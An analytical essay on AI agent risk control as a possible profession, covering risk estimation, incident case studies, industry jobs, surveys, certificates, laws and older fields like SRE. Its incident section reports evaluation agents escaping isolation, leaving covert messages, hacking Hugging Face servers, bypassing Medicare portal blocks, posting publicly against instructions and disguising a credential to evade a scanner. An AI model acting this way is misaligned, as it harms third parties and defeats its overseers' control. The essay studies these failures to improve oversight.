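Pan and colleagues say that an engineer "does not need a new statistical method to begin". But repairing a model may differ from repairing a machine more deeply than the shared word "repair" suggests. Replacing a worn bearing rarely damages the rest of a machine, whereas retraining a model to stop double refunds could make it worse at reading dates. They recognise this danger in systems that update themselves, and want engineers to treat every retained update as a repair that needs independent tests.

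They approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

They also warn that a few agent failures may be far worse than the rest, which makes the average misleading. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and makes a $60 mistake on 1% of them. Those mistakes cost an average of 60 cents a request, or $6,000 a month. Suppose each request also carries a one-in-a-million chance of exposing every customer's records, at a cost of $5 million. That adds an expected $5 a request, or $50,000 a month. The retailer should expect such a leak about once in eight years. Most of its risk therefore comes from an event that will probably not appear in its records, so nobody can estimate the event's probability by counting past cases.

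### What their cases demonstrate

Pan and colleagues illustrate the programme with three cases. The most informative is an analysis of 479 disengagements by self-driving cars in California, from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode, which is usually much less serious than a crash. For each company, they model the expected number in month t as

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

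so that e^β is the monthly change in the rate per mile. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate was only about a seventh of Zoox's. The rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI. Waymo's fell by 2%, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as simple random events would, and after allowing for that, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from chance.

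The same reasoning would help the retailer. If failures rise from 40 in November to 60 in December while requests double from 10,000 to 20,000 over the holidays, the failure rate falls from 0.4% to 0.3%. A retailer that counted only failures might think the agent was getting worse.

Of the other two cases, one concerns an image classifier under deliberate attack, and the other concerns simulated errors that spread between the parts of a car's vision system. None of the three cases involves a language-model agent. They show that established statistics work on several kinds of AI when good records exist, but Pan and colleagues say that public data on agents does not yet include the records such an analysis needs. Each case also uses only one or two methods, and none required an organisation to combine a test result, a permission and a service target, so they don't test the argument from interdependence.

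Pan and colleagues also do not show that the programme reduces harm. They describe their recommended controls on an agent's information, memory and actions as sound practice, but acknowledge that nobody has measured the controls' effect in the field. They mention a "program owner" who would act on the results, but they propose a set of methods, not a job. Incidents are better evidence of what happens when nobody fills that position.

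### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and it ran in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, though no OpenAI employee had told them to do any of this.

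Several reasonable decisions had combined badly. The evaluators ran the models without the usual safeguards because they wanted to measure the models' full ability, and gave some agents far more time to reason than customers get. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Infrastructure staff had provided a shared internal service for installing software, partly so that agents would not need direct access to public sites. Agents with plenty of time and tasks they could not solve looked for a way round their restrictions and found one through this service. They also used it to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

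A better-designed test might have put less strain on the isolation, which would have withstood a worse test if it had been stronger. OpenAI needed someone to consider the test design and the isolation together before the run began.

OpenAI also had warnings, which reached different people at different times.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how important this was |
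| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service | They took it offline, closed the known holes, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

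The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents without naming its source. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

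The response of 5 July is the most instructive because it was good by ordinary security standards. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told the software's developer about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. But patching a flaw does not remove what a model has learned, and some of the models had trained during the weeks when the board and the forbidden internet access existed. Within days, their agents had found another way to communicate. Security responders are trained to ask how an intruder got in. Here someone also needed to ask why the company's own model kept trying and whether its training had rewarded that.

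OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can require people from several specialist teams. This is good evidence that agent failures fall between specialisms. But OpenAI also says in the same report that such incidents do not "rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are still essential. Many of the test environments had shared a single set of credentials for the software service, which security engineers would have considered bad practice long before AI agents existed.

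OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes another control that the company had but did not use on these evaluations. OpenAI already ran monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It estimates that its present monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of what these agents did before making it.

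Afterwards OpenAI withdrew the test, shut down the research model mainly responsible and tightened isolation. It also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to misconduct by a model, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Two quieter cases from internal tests

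On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different problem, involving an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen its training method, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

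This looks like prompt injection without an attacker. The model followed text it read while working instead of an instruction from the people it worked for, although whoever wrote the benchmark had only meant to explain how to enter. A security team looking for hostile messages would have found none. An evaluator who measured only the quality of the result would have recorded the run as very successful.

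In another task, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result nobody would approve. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the work. In replays of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model does not always repeat the same misconduct in a replay.

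Existing practice mostly worked in this case. OpenAI released the model to a few people, watched what happened, paused access, fixed the problems and restored access, much as a site reliability engineer would with any risky release. But OpenAI says it restored access several weeks before 20 July, so it seems to have been using a monitor for long sequences at about the time it was running its hacking tests without one.

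The third case began earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent in an internal evaluation was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "found a way around those blocks". The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. The details of how the agent got in are not public.

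The delay in reporting the breach drew more criticism than the access itself. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for disclosures and said it had spent the intervening time validating and investigating the facts. Services Australia took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra.

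OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the intrusion there. That was an emergency with live credentials at risk, while the Medicare access was two months old by the time OpenAI found it. Even so, a month is a long time to spend verifying an intrusion before telling the system's owner, who could have helped. There were also failures on the Australian side. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the investigation would examine why government systems had not noticed. The portal was old, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

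### Were these agents deployed?

All three OpenAI cases happened during internal testing or evaluation, and the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion also appeared in training. But an agent is deployed when it has access to real systems. The agent that visited the Medicare portal was deployed from the start because it was using the live internet. The agents in the hacking test became deployed when they escaped. No one had decided to deploy them, so no one had done the checks that normally come before deployment.

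This is a weakness in dividing the work by stage. If evaluators are responsible for an agent until release and reliability engineers afterwards, nobody is responsible for an agent that reaches real systems before release. The cases are also poor guides to ordinary business use, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, restoring the software and instructions used in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in the same test.

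The database deletion at PocketOS is the only one of the four cases that comes from ordinary commercial use. The evidence for it is weaker than for the others because it comes from Scott's short second-hand account.

| Incident and setting | What failed | Existing field with a suitable control | Did anyone own the decision? | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026: internal test | Isolation, and the handling of early warnings | Security: separate credentials and stronger isolation. Reliability: rules for halting a faulty run | Unclear: staff could advise, but the right to stop the test needed clarifying | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, rules on who stops and restarts a run |
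| Public GitHub post: internal evaluation during limited internal use | Isolation, and obedience to instructions in long tasks | Security: no outside connections by default. Reliability: staged release | Yes, apparently: OpenAI paused access and later restored it | Tests based on the failures, monitoring of whole sequences |
| Medicare portal, June 2026: internal evaluation on the live internet | Respect for refusals, detection on both sides, prompt notice | Security: access control and breach notification | Unclear who had to tell the government, and when | An Australian taskforce and forensic investigation; a request to move the data |
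| PocketOS: live use | A token with too much access, and backups within reach of the same agent | Security: least privilege. Infrastructure: separate backups, approval for deletions | Nobody had to approve the deletion | Not established; Pan and colleagues list narrower permissions and reversible deletion among possible repairs |

### Knowledge, application or ownership?

For every row of the table, an existing field already offered a control. That is weaker evidence against a new discipline than it seems, because after an incident people can nearly always find an old rule that would have prevented it. It is harder to know beforehand which rule matters and where. OpenAI had tested and validated its agents' environment, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

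PocketOS is the clearest case of a failure to apply known controls, because the token would have been too powerful no matter who used it. The Medicare case is also mainly a failure to apply controls, but the month's delay in telling the victim suggests that it was unclear who was responsible for doing so.

The GitHub post is closer to a case of missing knowledge. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour, and the company had to learn that its models remember instructions less well during long tasks. It could discover this safely with existing methods, but could not have predicted it from them.

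Hugging Face is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI's security staff had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the breach, and they repaired a serious hole without recognising the behaviour behind it. Security training may not prepare people for an intruder that their own company is training, or it may be that nobody told them what another team had seen in May. If knowing this would have led them to keep the tests switched off, OpenAI needed better communication and a clear owner; if they would have restarted the tests anyway, it needed people with different knowledge. OpenAI's account doesn't settle this, but its remedies (named teams, set triggers and explicit rights to stop and restart) have more to do with ownership than with knowledge.

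Outside readers have mostly agreed. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, treats the case as a failure of incident response, though the firm's advisers say broader questions remain about the standards and governance the industry should adopt. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) objects to saying the model "went rogue", because it kept pursuing its assigned goal after containment failed. He argues that people and institutions bear the consequences of what an agent does, so they have to turn their responsibility into controls before it acts. In particular, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it, a rule accountants have long applied to clerks.

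Most of what went wrong in these four cases happened because known controls were not applied, and warnings and notices moved slowly because ownership was unclear. Missing knowledge played a smaller part, and the gaps were mainly about how models behave over long tasks and what they learn from faulty ones. The cases therefore support the role claim better than the knowledge claim.

These four incidents cannot show how common each cause is. Three come from a single company, which published unusually detailed accounts. It found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted it to search its records, and companies that don't search may never find similar incidents. Break-ins also attract more attention than a year of slightly wrong refunds, so published cases probably overstate failures of containment and understate silent failures. Pan and colleagues use such narratives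 only to classify causes and refuse to calculate rates from them, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

Clearer ownership alone would not have been enough either. OpenAI's 30-minute rule might have stopped the test two weeks before the breach if it had applied to the alert of 27 June. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone has to recognise that an alert is that severe. The staff on call that day traced the activity to agents using a software service as a message board and advised letting the test continue.

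## Who does this work now, and what training and standards exist for it?

In June 2026, a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was advertising for an *Agentic Risk Analyst* to bring together warnings about agents from across the company. The advertisement survives in a copy on the job board Hotfix that dates from 15 June or earlier. The analyst would keep a company-wide list of serious agent risks, recording who owned each one, what the company was doing about it, which decisions were outstanding and what danger remained. The analyst would also measure how much the list covered, how many risks had owners, how long decisions took and whether the promised work was finished.

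If the retailer kept such a list, one entry might record that the refund agent sometimes pays a claim twice when the payment system is slow. The payments team owns the risk and has made the system reject a second card refund on the same order, but the agent can still send a gift voucher on top of the refund. If nobody has decided what to do about the vouchers within 40 days, the analyst takes the question to a manager who can decide.

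At OpenAI, a person in this job might have told the on-call staff in June what another team had seen in May. Others would still have had to decide whether to stop the test, because OpenAI wanted someone who could get results "without direct authority". The job's measures also track how the company handles its risks, not how much harm its agents do. A company could do well on these measures by finding an owner for every risk and settling every question within a week, even if its agents kept paying the wrong people.

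The post is not in an undated list of 816 openings on OpenAI's careers page. The company may have filled, dropped or renamed it, so the advertisement is evidence of what OpenAI thought it needed in June, but not of what anyone there does now.

### The technical jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI recruits separately for engineering roles. Two of them are on its Agent Safety team. The *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* would build controls on what agents do, including agents that review other agents' actions. The *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would train models to act more safely and turn real incidents into repeatable tests. The *Security Engineer, Agent Security* would join a different team, which isolates agents and controls their identities and network access.

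| Post | Background OpenAI wants | Experience with AI safety or AI security | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analyst | Typically seven or more years in security, trust and safety, investigations or a related field | Familiarity with AI safety and the ways agents fail | $288,000–425,000 |
| Safety researcher, oversight | Strong instincts for systems or security | Welcome but not required | $380,000–500,000 |
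| Safety researcher, training and evaluations | Research, machine-learning engineering or quantitative work | Not required | $380,000–500,000 |
| Security engineer | Software engineering, isolation, network and cloud security | "Nice-to-have" | $266,000–445,000 |

For the three technical posts, OpenAI is willing to hire good people from existing fields and let them learn about agents on the job. This may be because the old skills are nearly sufficient, or because too few people have the new ones for OpenAI to insist on them. The advertisements don't show which. Of the four posts, only the analyst's requires prior knowledge of how agents fail, though it involves the least engineering.

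The oversight researcher's targets are more closely tied to harm than the analyst's. OpenAI wants its controls to miss fewer harmful actions, but also to cause fewer unnecessary blocks and delays and require fewer approvals from people. These goals conflict. Suppose a reviewing program checks all 10,000 of the refund agent's monthly decisions, of which 100 are wrong. It stops 80 of those, but also 2% of the 9,900 good decisions, or 198. Staff then have 278 cases a month to check, most of them good refunds, and 20 wrong refunds still get through. A stricter program would let fewer wrong refunds through but send staff more good ones to check. Security engineers already face this problem with intrusion alarms, although the thing under review here is new.

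At Google, reliability engineers oversee some of the company's agents, whereas Anthropic's reliability team concentrates on keeping Claude available.

### Thirty-five developers at IBM

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of an agent with users. The most common areas were customer support and information technology, with seven developers each.

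Each developer first completed a questionnaire about the product and the risks relevant to it. In an interview of about an hour, the developer then ranked five of those risks, which the researchers had picked at random, and explained the order. Finally, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk that the team had tried to reduce.

A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For the refund agent, the event might be a double payment. One cause is a slow payment system. A unique reference number on each claim is a preventive control because it lets the payment system reject duplicates. The consequence is lost money, which the daily refund cap limits, so the cap is a protective control. The diagram makes it easy to see if a team has put all its effort into one side.

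The developers most often worried about inaccurate models (19 of 35), actions that nobody could explain or trace (16), and leaks of confidential or personal information (14). When ranking risks, they gave priority to those that threatened the product. Fourteen considered how well the agent did its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how bad a failure in live use would be, and 11 whether the company might break the law. One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because it came later in the product plan. Wider harms such as job losses got less attention.

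The controls they used will look familiar to engineers in the older fields.

| Control | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows and limits on output | 15 | The agent follows a set sequence of steps |
| Checks on actions | 14 | A second model checks whether the agent's explanation fits the steps it recommends |
| Ordinary software practice | 14 | Backups, monitoring and code review |
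| Visible traces and sources | 13 | Users can see what information the agent relied on |
| Filters on data | 11 | A program masks personal details |
| Access control | 9 | The agent may not combine a confidential sales database with web search |
| Fewer or narrower tools | 8 | Each tool has one clear purpose |
| Human approval | 7 | A person confirms a deletion |

Many of these controls limit the agent's freedom to act. Lee and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty, since the company is selling that freedom. Twelve developers said reducing risk could make the agent perform worse, and 22 mentioned the extra engineering it required.

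Thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and 17 worried that existing controls behaved inconsistently, often because they were themselves language models. This is the study's best evidence for the knowledge claim, but some of it may reflect unfamiliarity with older methods. Developers often wrote the limits on an agent into its instructions, and one complained that these were "not really constraints". A security engineer would have expected that and enforced the limits in ordinary code. Other complaints are harder to answer with older methods. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether a given answer was correct, which access control doesn't help with.

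The count of 13, or 37% of the sample, is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Lee and colleagues interviewed people from one company who already had experience with agent risks, and counted how many raised each subject. Someone who never mentioned mature controls may have had excellent ones or none. The three people who sorted the interviews into themes also worked for IBM at the time, although they discussed the sorting with colleagues from outside the company. The study is more useful for showing how risks go unaddressed inside a large company that already has an AI ethics board and software for governing AI.

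Ownership is a large part of that. Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or fell outside what they saw as their job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that built the tool did not consider fixing it a priority, so the agent's developers had to work around it. Another developer built an agent from several teams' parts and found it hard to say who was responsible when it did something wrong. Developers also disagreed about how much responsibility users have. One thought an office worker was to blame if the agent worked badly, while another thought nobody should lose their job over an agent's mistake.

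Unclear ownership became visible at OpenAI after a break-in. The IBM interviews suggest that it also occurs in ordinary product work, where no incident forces anyone to resolve it.

### Who is responsible in other companies?

Most surveys cover AI governance, which includes privacy, fairness and legal compliance as well as the risks from agents, so they are indirect evidence about who controls those risks. Their results also depend heavily on who is surveyed.

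The IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 2025). Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, IT in 17%, and security in only 5%.

IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 514 security chiefs and got different results, Hinton (2026) reports in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*.

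| Company's annual revenue | Security chiefs asked | Most common owner of AI governance | Security chief owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | Security chief, 26% | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer, 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

The surveys are two years apart, and one asked about departments while the other asked about executives. The choice of respondents probably also made a difference. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, concedes that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias. The numbers are also small. In the largest companies, the chief AI officer's lead over the chief information officer, 22% to 18%, is a difference of about three people.

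In each size group, 15% to 19% of security chiefs said no single executive was accountable. So most companies have an accountable executive, and Hinton reports that large companies are now also naming heads of AI security. But an executive who answers for all of a company's AI may not know about the gap that lets the refund agent send a voucher after a card refund.

Casovan told AdExchanger that "there isn't a consistent model yet". Some companies add AI to a privacy officer's existing work, and others make it a new job and give privacy to someone else. BSI, the British standards body, likewise found several arrangements in use and no single best one. It considers a title such as chief AI officer less important than the power and resources to act, which are often scarce. ISACA, an association for auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team among its respondents had shrunk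 from eight people to five in a year. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) draws on the IAPP's 2026 survey of nearly 600 respondents, 77% of whom put at least one internal problem, such as outdated processes or an insufficient budget, among their three main digital risks.

Two surveys cover agents directly, both by companies that sell help with AI governance. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports on one by OneTrust, which makes governance software. In that survey, 87% of respondents' organisations encouraged the use of agents, including 40% that did so while still developing their controls. Only 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined throughout the life of an AI system. Nearly half reported that an AI system or agent had taken an unapproved action at least once in the past year. Such actions could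 range from deleting a database to sending an email a day early, so the figure doesn't measure harm.

The audit firm Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 professionals in the United States. Of their organisations, 46% had agents in live use, but only 44% had incident procedures written for AI. The chief information officer or head of IT was ultimately accountable for AI risks in 37%. While 74% of the organisations thought they could pass an AI audit, 27% called their own governance fully mature. Schellman's headline presents the 27% as the share that "actually are" ready, but a company could pass an audit without being fully mature, and Schellman did not audit anyone for the survey.

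These companies do moderately well on recognised responsibility, since most can name a responsible executive. But none of the surveys covered whether that person answers for particular agents and can switch them off. The IBM interviews and OpenAI's advertisement for an analyst without direct authority suggest that this combination of responsibility and authority is less common than the executive titles imply.

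### What do the certificates certify?

A lack of training was already a complaint before agents became common. In a 2023 survey by the IAPP, 33% of respondents cited a lack of professional training and certification in AI governance, and 31% cited a lack of qualified people. In the following year's survey, only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no more staff within 12 months. (The IAPP sells training, so a shortage of trained people is good for its business.)

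The IAPP introduced a certificate for AI governance professionals in 2024, with a multiple-choice exam. ISACA followed in 2025 with certificates in auditing AI and in managing its security, for people who already held certain older qualifications. Such exams can test whether a candidate knows the law, the usual frameworks and the main kinds of risk, and could include a question on whether it is safe to repeat a failed payment. They can't show whether the candidate can find the fault in a working agent and stop it.

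A practical exam could give candidates a copy of the retailer's systems, a refund agent with five planted faults, and a day to work on it. One fault might be an instruction hidden in a courier's note, and another a cap that resets at midnight. Candidates would gain marks for each fault found and each wrong payment prevented. They would lose marks for blocking good refunds, since otherwise they could prevent every wrong payment by switching the agent off. Examiners would need to change the faults regularly, and to test the exam first on experienced engineers to see whether they did better than beginners. If they didn't, that would weaken the claim that the work requires specialist knowledge.

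People have to agree on what the job is before anyone can set such an exam. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* describes the IAPP's attempt to define it, which the IAPP published on 30 September 2026. The IAPP collected public job descriptions between January and July 2026, combined them with its surveys and other research, and sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance, though many jobs overlapped. Casovan hopes to link the job profiles to courses or to a European standard for computing skills, but says that the market has to mature first. The IAPP sells courses and so has a reason to say otherwise, which makes this a fairly strong sign that the training is not ready.

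The framework probably leaves out some of the people who control agents. The IAPP looked for job descriptions that explicitly called for AI governance work, and the job description of a site reliability engineer who spends half the week limiting what agents can do might not mention it. Risk control as defined here would also be split across at least three of the eight types (technical, risk and assurance), so the framework doesn't treat it as one job.

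Other certificates are for organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and Schellman is one of the bodies that can certify companies against it. Schellman also audits against AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. These audits may well improve practice, since a company that expects an auditor has a reason to record who is responsible for what. But the retailer could hold a certificate for its management system and still employ nobody who can tell from the logs why its agent paid twice.

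The field therefore does not yet meet the training test. A newcomer can study AI law and management, and can learn reliability, security or evaluation through the usual routes. Most people seem to learn the part specific to agents at work, where there may be nobody to learn from. Nine of the IBM developers said agents were too new for established guidance or expertise, and one said there were "zero resources available". Another missed having senior colleagues, because so few people had built agents before.

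### Laws that ask for competent people

Laws could create demand for training even where employers don't, and the clearest case is the European Union's AI Act. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer must also design the system so that those people can intervene and stop it. The Act therefore requires overseers to have both knowledge and the power to act, which OpenAI's analyst job does not combine.

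The duty depends on what a system is used for, not on whether it is an agent. Credit scoring, hiring and some medical triage count as high-risk. Customer refunds are not on the list, so the refund agent is probably outside this duty, although the same retailer would come under it if it used an agent to screen job applicants. The duty isn't in force yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In Schellman's survey of American organisations, 29% had done something to prepare for the AI Act, compared with 89% for American rules.

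California's AB 1405 deals with a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 deals with a duty to undergo audits. An audit duty applies to organisations and creates work for people who examine other people's controls. The retailer would still need somebody to choose the refund cap before an auditor could ask how it was chosen. Customers can use a register to see who claims to be an auditor, but a listing is evidence of skill only if applicants must demonstrate some to join.

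The AI Act has a similar gap, because it requires competence without naming a qualification that proves it. If an agent rejected hundreds of suitable job applicants and one of them sued, the employer might have to show that the agent's overseer was competent. The employer could cite her years in security, an exam in AI governance and perhaps a course from the agent's vendor. The court would then have to decide what a competent overseer should have noticed, because no professional body has yet written that down in a form a court could apply.

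## What happened when comparable fields became separate disciplines?

Five older fields are similar enough to AI agent risk control to be useful comparisons: site reliability engineering (SRE), software engineering, cybersecurity, model risk management in banks, and system safety engineering. In each, people had to decide who should do a new kind of technical work and whether to certify them. The fields separated from their parent fields to different degrees, and for most of them the evidence that separation reduced failures is weak.

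### A job title without a licence

Before site reliability engineering (SRE), developers typically wrote a service and system administrators ran it. Developers wanted to release features, while administrators, who had to deal with the resulting faults, wanted few changes. Administrators therefore introduced launch reviews. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on SRE describes how developers avoided these reviews by calling their launches "flag flips" or "incremental updates", or by splitting up a product so that fewer features needed review. Similarly, if a retailer reviewed every new version of its refund agent, developers might avoid review by describing a new prompt as a change of wording.

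In 2003, Ben Treynor Sloss took charge of a seven-person production team at Google and built it around software engineers. He told Murphy, in *In Conversation*, that before Google set up a formal site reliability engineering (SRE) team, members of his team were already using software to solve problems that people had previously solved by hand. Google capped routine operational work at half of the engineers' time. An overloaded team could hand work back, which left developers with a reason to build reliable services.

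Site reliability engineering (SRE) had its own conference by 2014, and a book spread its methods further. *Site Reliability Engineer*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says Google had more than 1,000 site reliability engineers by 2016. It also says small companies often lack the scale to need dedicated ones. The job requires no licence, and each employer decides who is qualified.

DevOps, a movement that took its name from a 2009 conference in Belgium, grew out of the same conflict. Under DevOps, the developers who write a service also help to run it. In practice, DevOps and SRE overlap. Packt's *Real-World SRE* describes developers and administrators gradually taking on each other's work, in joint teams that companies called either SRE or DevOps. Google's book treats SRE as one way of doing DevOps, with some additions.

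Under DevOps, the people who write the refund agent's prompts would also respond when it pays a refund twice. Under SRE, a specialist would respond, but could hand responsibility for the agent back to its developers if it failed too often. Many of the same methods work in either arrangement.

The best-known evidence on the results of SRE comes from surveys by DORA, Google's research programme. In 2022, DORA found that teams in the early stages of adopting SRE practices saw little benefit, while those further along reported better reliability. The surveys can't show that SRE caused the improvement, because respondents were describing their own organisations and teams that persist with SRE may also have more money or better managers.

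### An examination that 81 people took

Software engineering had a name before it had settled methods. The 1968 NATO conference responded to software that was late, over budget and unreliable, and people spent the following decades working out what software engineers should know. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, published a full guide to the field's body of knowledge in 2004. The 2024 edition added chapters on operations and security, so software engineering was still absorbing work from neighbouring fields.

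Licensing was more controversial. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and practitioners, opposed licensing in 1999. The next year, the ACM withdrew from its joint work with the IEEE Computer Society because the body of knowledge had become too closely tied to licensing.

The ACM thought that knowledge of software was too immature for a licence to guarantee reliable products. It also objected to using a licence designed for civil engineers, because it believed this would give the public false assurance and exclude many of the most capable people. Better methods could weaken the first objection, but the second would still apply if the licence tested the wrong things.

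Supporters of licensing software engineers went ahead with an exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the exams that American states use to license engineers. Ten state licensing boards wrote in support of a software exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

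NCEES first offered the exam in 2013. It reported in 2018 that 81 candidates had taken the exam over five sittings, an average of about 16 per sitting, and that only 19 had registered for April 2018. NCEES rules required a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. NCEES discontinued the exam after April 2019.

According to IEEE-USA, one reason for the low numbers was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and many competent software engineers had not studied the material for it. This supports the ACM's warning about excluding capable people. Another likely reason is that most American states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so few software engineers needed the licence. The low numbers show that demand was weak, but they don't show whether licensed engineers wrote safer software, and 81 candidates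 would be too few to find out.

### Cybersecurity

Companies were using passwords, access controls and encryption long before they had security departments. Citicorp hired Steve Katz in 1995, after a Russian hacker moved about $10 million out of customers' accounts. People often call Katz the first chief information security officer. Private professional certifications multiplied in the 1990s, and by 2013 the American government wanted to know whether to make information security a profession.

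The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) set out criteria that agencies and employers could use to decide whether to professionalize each specialty. The occupation should be well defined, with stable skills, responsibilities and boundaries. There should be evidence that the workforce has a problem professional standards could remedy, such as missing skills or a lack of accountability. The benefits of professionalizing should also outweigh the drawbacks, since an entry requirement can keep out good people during a shortage and a certificate can test knowledge that is already out of date.

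The Council concluded that the cybersecurity workforce was too broad and diverse to treat as a single occupation or profession. *Cybersecurity not ready for professionalization*, a summary of the Council's report, notes that the Council still recognised a need for specialised knowledge and intensive training. Diana Burley, who co-chaired the committee, pointed to rapid changes in technology, threats and methods of defence. In the terms used here, the Council judged cybersecurity a discipline not ready to become a profession.

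Agents meet only some of the same criteria. The IBM developers' complaints about missing guidance and unclear responsibility are evidence of a deficiency. But the occupation is hardly stable when a supplier's update can invalidate a retailer's tests, and employers have not agreed on whether it is one job. By the Council's standard, a common exam for everyone who controls agents would therefore be premature, though a narrower exam, such as one on testing agents against prompt injection, might not be.

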